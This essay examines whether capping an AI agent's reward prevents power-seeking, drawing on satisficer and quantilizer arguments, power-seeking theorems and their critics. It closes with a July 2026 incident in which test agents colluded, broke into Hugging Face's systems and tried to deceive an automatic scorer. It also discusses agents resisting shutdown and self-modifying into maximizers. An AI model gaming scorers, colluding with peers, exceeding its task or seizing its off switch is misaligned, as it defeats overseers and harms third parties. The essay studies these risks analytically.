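The argument depends on where the designer puts the limit. A satisficer that accepts any expected score of at least 39 will accept 39.6, so it has no reason to get backup servers, although nothing stops it from getting them. Armstrong's example is this kind of agent, a machine with a target of nine paperclips that meets its target once it is 90% sure of having built ten.

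The satisficer also accepts reckless gambles, as with the untested script in the earlier example. A plan with a 1% chance of closing 4,000 tickets and a 99% chance of closing none has an expected score of 40, so the satisficer accepts it. A machine that maximizes its expected capped score values the same plan at 0.4 and rejects it, but that machine keeps taking further steps to make success more certain.

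A designer might try to repair the satisficer by requiring its expected score to stay at or above the target level once it gets there. Armstrong answers that the machine could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached that level, since its expected score can't fall if it receives no new information.

### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

Armstrong's main objection is that a satisficer can reach its target score by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer scores at least as high on average as an otherwise equal agent that settles for less, unless others punish agents for being maximizers. So a satisficer that could reach its target with its own plan could also reach it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the planning to its new self. This is easier than following its own plan if that plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple.

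Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has nothing to gain from becoming a maximiser. They are right, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong in that case. Becoming a maximiser is one of many acceptable actions, and whether the machine picks it depends on its rule for choosing among them. A rule that favours the least computing time could easily pick it.

In some situations, though, a satisficer has to change to meet its own standard. A reader described a game show in which a contestant will accept any expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she turns them down. She knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

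She could avoid rewriting herself by judging whole strategies instead of single moves. She would then choose the strategy "refuse nine, take ten" at the start and stick to it. A maximizer would follow the same strategy here, because only the best strategy reaches the level. Where several strategies reach it, her original rule for choosing among them still applies, and she does not have to behave like a maximizer. The objection is therefore strongest when the designer sets the level close to the best the agent can achieve.

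A satisficer that cannot edit its own program might build a separate maximizer. This could be worse, because the satisficer may stop once it has enough while the maximizer keeps running unsupervised. A worker with a target of 30 tickets would create the same problem by handing her queue to a contractor on uncapped commission. A two-sided target, such as exactly 30 tickets, gives the agent a reason to avoid this, since a system that maximizes tickets would overshoot. The agent could still build a system that maximizes the chance of hitting the target exactly, and that system would keep trying to become more certain that it had.

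For a quantilizer, the limit of 1/*q* bounds this risk. If staff hand their work to a maximizer on one day in 100,000 and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer does so on at most one day in 10,000, or at most about a 2.5% chance over 250 working days. That is not obviously small, since even a single handover of control may be irreversible. But the designer can estimate the figure and lower it by raising *q*, whereas a satisficer's chance depends on whatever rule breaks its ties.

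### What it means to "tend to" seek power

The certainty argument starts from a known objective. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an agent is likely to do when its objective is unspecified. They extend earlier theorems, which covered only agents that choose the best available action, to many other agents, including satisficers.

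Their example comes from Pac-Man, a video game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power in their sense because it leaves more outcomes available.

We assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order. The satisficer in the table accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and chooses at random among those it accepts.

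| Cherry | Apple | Death | Maximizer's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 50% |

"Tend to" has an exact meaning here. Take any assignment of utilities and list all its reorderings. Let *F* be the number of reorderings that make survival more likely than death, and *G* the number that make death more likely than survival. The agent tends to survive if, whatever assignment one starts from,

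*F* ≥ *n* × *G*

where *n* measures how much larger the set of outcomes after survival is. With two fruits and one death, *n* is 2. The maximizer has *F* = 4 and *G* = 2, so it just meets the condition. The satisficer has *F* = 2 and *G* = 0, which also meets it, because the four ties do not count. (Turner and Tadepalli's caption states that two-thirds of the orderings strictly favour survival for every rule they tabulate, but for the satisficer their own entries show one-third.)

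Averaged over the six rows, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. Satisficing makes the choice less extreme in each row but does not lower the average. Choosing among the three outcomes at random would also give two-thirds. The tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes that require survival, so making the agent less ambitious does not change it. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Such rules include always picking the worst outcome and maximizing with ties broken at random, which a capped reward often produces.

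Turner and Tadepalli call these rules retargetable, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes redirects the agent from one to the other. Choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. In their example, turning a car's wheel at random will not take anyone to a randomly chosen destination. The result therefore matters little in practice unless the agent is competent. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. A better explorer can leave the room, and most rewards then give it a reason to. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally make agents easier to retarget.

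Their theorem covers quantilizers only if the base distribution gives every option the same probability. A quantilizer whose base distribution is built from people's habits is harder to retarget, because changing the scores doesn't change the habits. At the help desk with *q* = 0.5, the quantilizer closes tickets unread on 0.2% of days, even though this has the highest score, 500, and careful work scores only 20. If those two scores were swapped, the quantilizer would work carefully every day, rather than on 0.2% of days.

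Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world. They write that their result is no cause for concern if the agent shares people's interests or if its way of deciding is not retargetable. They also worry less about an agent that can be retargeted only toward different immediate actions, such as which button to press, and not toward different final outcomes.

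### How much the theorems predict

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting the objectives that favour power does not show how a particular agent will behave. He criticizes the 2021 theorem about maximizers that Turner and Tadepalli generalized, but expects many of his remarks to apply to its successors. An agent that values being shut down will shut down, even though most reorderings of its values would have led it to do otherwise, because it acts on the values it has.

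This objection is a good one in the help desk case, because the firm wrote the objective rather than picking it at random. The designer can work through the certainty argument with her actual cap and risks to find out whether the machine would resist being switched off. Counting is more useful when nobody knows what values a system has learned in training. Even then, it predicts behaviour only if training is about as likely to produce one ordering of values as another, which nobody has shown.

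Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how one describes the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can wander for ever but never leave. Dreamland offers more outcomes than the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most objectives favour entering it. Similarly, if one replaced death in Pac-Man with a sealed room that has ten colours of wallpaper, most orderings of utilities would send Pac-Man into the room.

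Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case a simple trick removes the danger, or they can reply that a sensible agent would regard all ten colours as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, but it requires them to give up counting outcomes, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

His broader complaint is about how far agents would go to gain power. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and about the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and a general preference for more options does not show that. Limited objectives make it even harder to show. The third set of backup servers is worth only 0.00004 to the machine, so almost any competing consideration would outweigh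 it, though a machine with no competing considerations would still take the servers.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead it to do. The results include a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which is close to the certainty argument, and a bias towards preserving the agent's present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open but doubts that it leads to disempowering people. Getting rid of people might close off options, since it leaves fewer others to deal with.

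In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of support for the claim that agents seek power by default, and do not try to refute it. He concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of little use for prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, control of the firm's servers and control of its customer list are both kinds of power, but which is greater depends on whether the agent cares about tickets or sales.

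Tarsney argues that the claim becomes more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A cap does not exempt an agent from his analysis, because all utilities in the analysis already lie between 0 and 1. But he assumes throughout that the agent maximizes expected utility, so his results do not directly cover a quantilizer, or a satisficer that accepts any sufficient expected score.

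### Managers who could build empires

People on flat pay may still pursue power, which suggests that limiting a reward is not enough to remove that pursuit. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Jensen argued that managers have reasons to expand a firm beyond its most profitable size, because growth puts more resources under their control and tends to raise their pay. The desire for control would remain under a flat wage, since a manager may enjoy running a large department even if it doesn't raise his salary.

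Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, found evidence against the idea that managers generally expand their firms when they face less pressure. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which gave managers less reason to fear losing their jobs after poor results. The affected firms then opened fewer new plants, although managers who had been held back from empire building would be expected to open more. The firms also closed fewer old plants and paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that many managers would rather avoid difficult decisions and quarrels than expand their firms.

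This is indirect evidence about flat pay, because the laws changed the threat of takeover and not the way firms paid their managers. An average can also hide a few determined empire builders, and even a few may be enough to matter. Still, the finding shows what many people do when an outside pressure eases, and it differs from what the certainty argument would lead one to expect from a machine. One possible reason is that the laws had already given these managers the security that others might have sought through power.

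Salaried people do seek security when they lack it, since a salary is a capped reward that might stop. An employee can make dismissal less likely by keeping essential knowledge to herself, and a manager can do so by steering the firm into projects that only he knows how to run. Economists call this entrenchment, and it is the nearest human equivalent of the backup servers.

Entrenchment is limited mainly by factors other than the pay schedule. Suppose a clerk on a flat wage and a machine with a capped reward both have a chance to take over the firm's computer network.

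| Restraint | Clerk on a flat wage | Machine with a capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or reward | no extra pay for the network | up to 0.4 a day from greater certainty |
| Limited ability | could not run the network alone | weakens as systems improve |
| Fatigue | every step takes effort | absent unless the objective includes a cost |
| Other aims | scruples, friends, evenings at home | only what training has left in the system |
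| Law and dismissal | may lose her job, reputation or liberty | being switched off matters only as lost reward |

Only the first row comes from the contract. The other four could account for nearly all of the good behaviour of most salaried staff, so that behaviour is weak evidence that a cap would restrain a machine. The threat of dismissal, in the last row, usually keeps a clerk honest, but the threat of being switched off gives a machine whose only goal is its reward a reason to get control of the switch.

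### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two research firms published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the reports, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining records of what the agents had done and written.

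The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it, rather than to steal the answers.

A test of this kind has a ceiling, since an agent can do no better than pass. Agents still strayed from the task they had been given, but this is weak evidence against caps because mistakes in the test made many of the tasks impossible. Agents with those tasks could reach the ceiling only by cheating, like the help desk machine with a target of 41.

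The agents' behaviour resembles the certainty argument more closely in one detail. They kept working because they were unsure they would get the reward, much as Armstrong's machine would keep counting its paperclips. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers that the scorer expected, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most of the work that followed went into getting round this check. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented it, so the answers they already had could have passed.

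The records do not settle whether the agents were maximizing their test scores and sought access to other computers as a means to that end. Consistent with that explanation, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had produced little that helped with the scorer. But the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that they joined partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk for the benefit of the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would hardly do unless it had already given up hope of passing. Some volunteers may have been in that position, since the agents who recruited them often looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to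 lose.

The scoring rule does not establish what the system was pursuing. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward during training shapes a system's behaviour without guaranteeing that the system pursues reward afterwards. OpenAI describes the main model in the incident, an internal one, as highly persistent, and a trained habit of never giving up could produce much of the same behaviour even if the model was not pursuing a score. METR could not question that model, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

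The incident does weaken one of Thorstad's reassurances. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. He asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. The agents in July also gave sensible reasons against what they were doing, but did it anyway, so a model's ability to explain why an action is wrong is evidently a poor guide to whether it will refrain. Nothing they did came near the catastrophe Thorstad discusses, however.

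Researchers could separate these explanations by giving similar agents tasks they can solve, confirming to the agents that they have passed, and leaving further access easy to obtain. An agent whose only goal was to pass would have no reason to take that access. If agents took it anyway, capping their scores would not be enough to prevent it.
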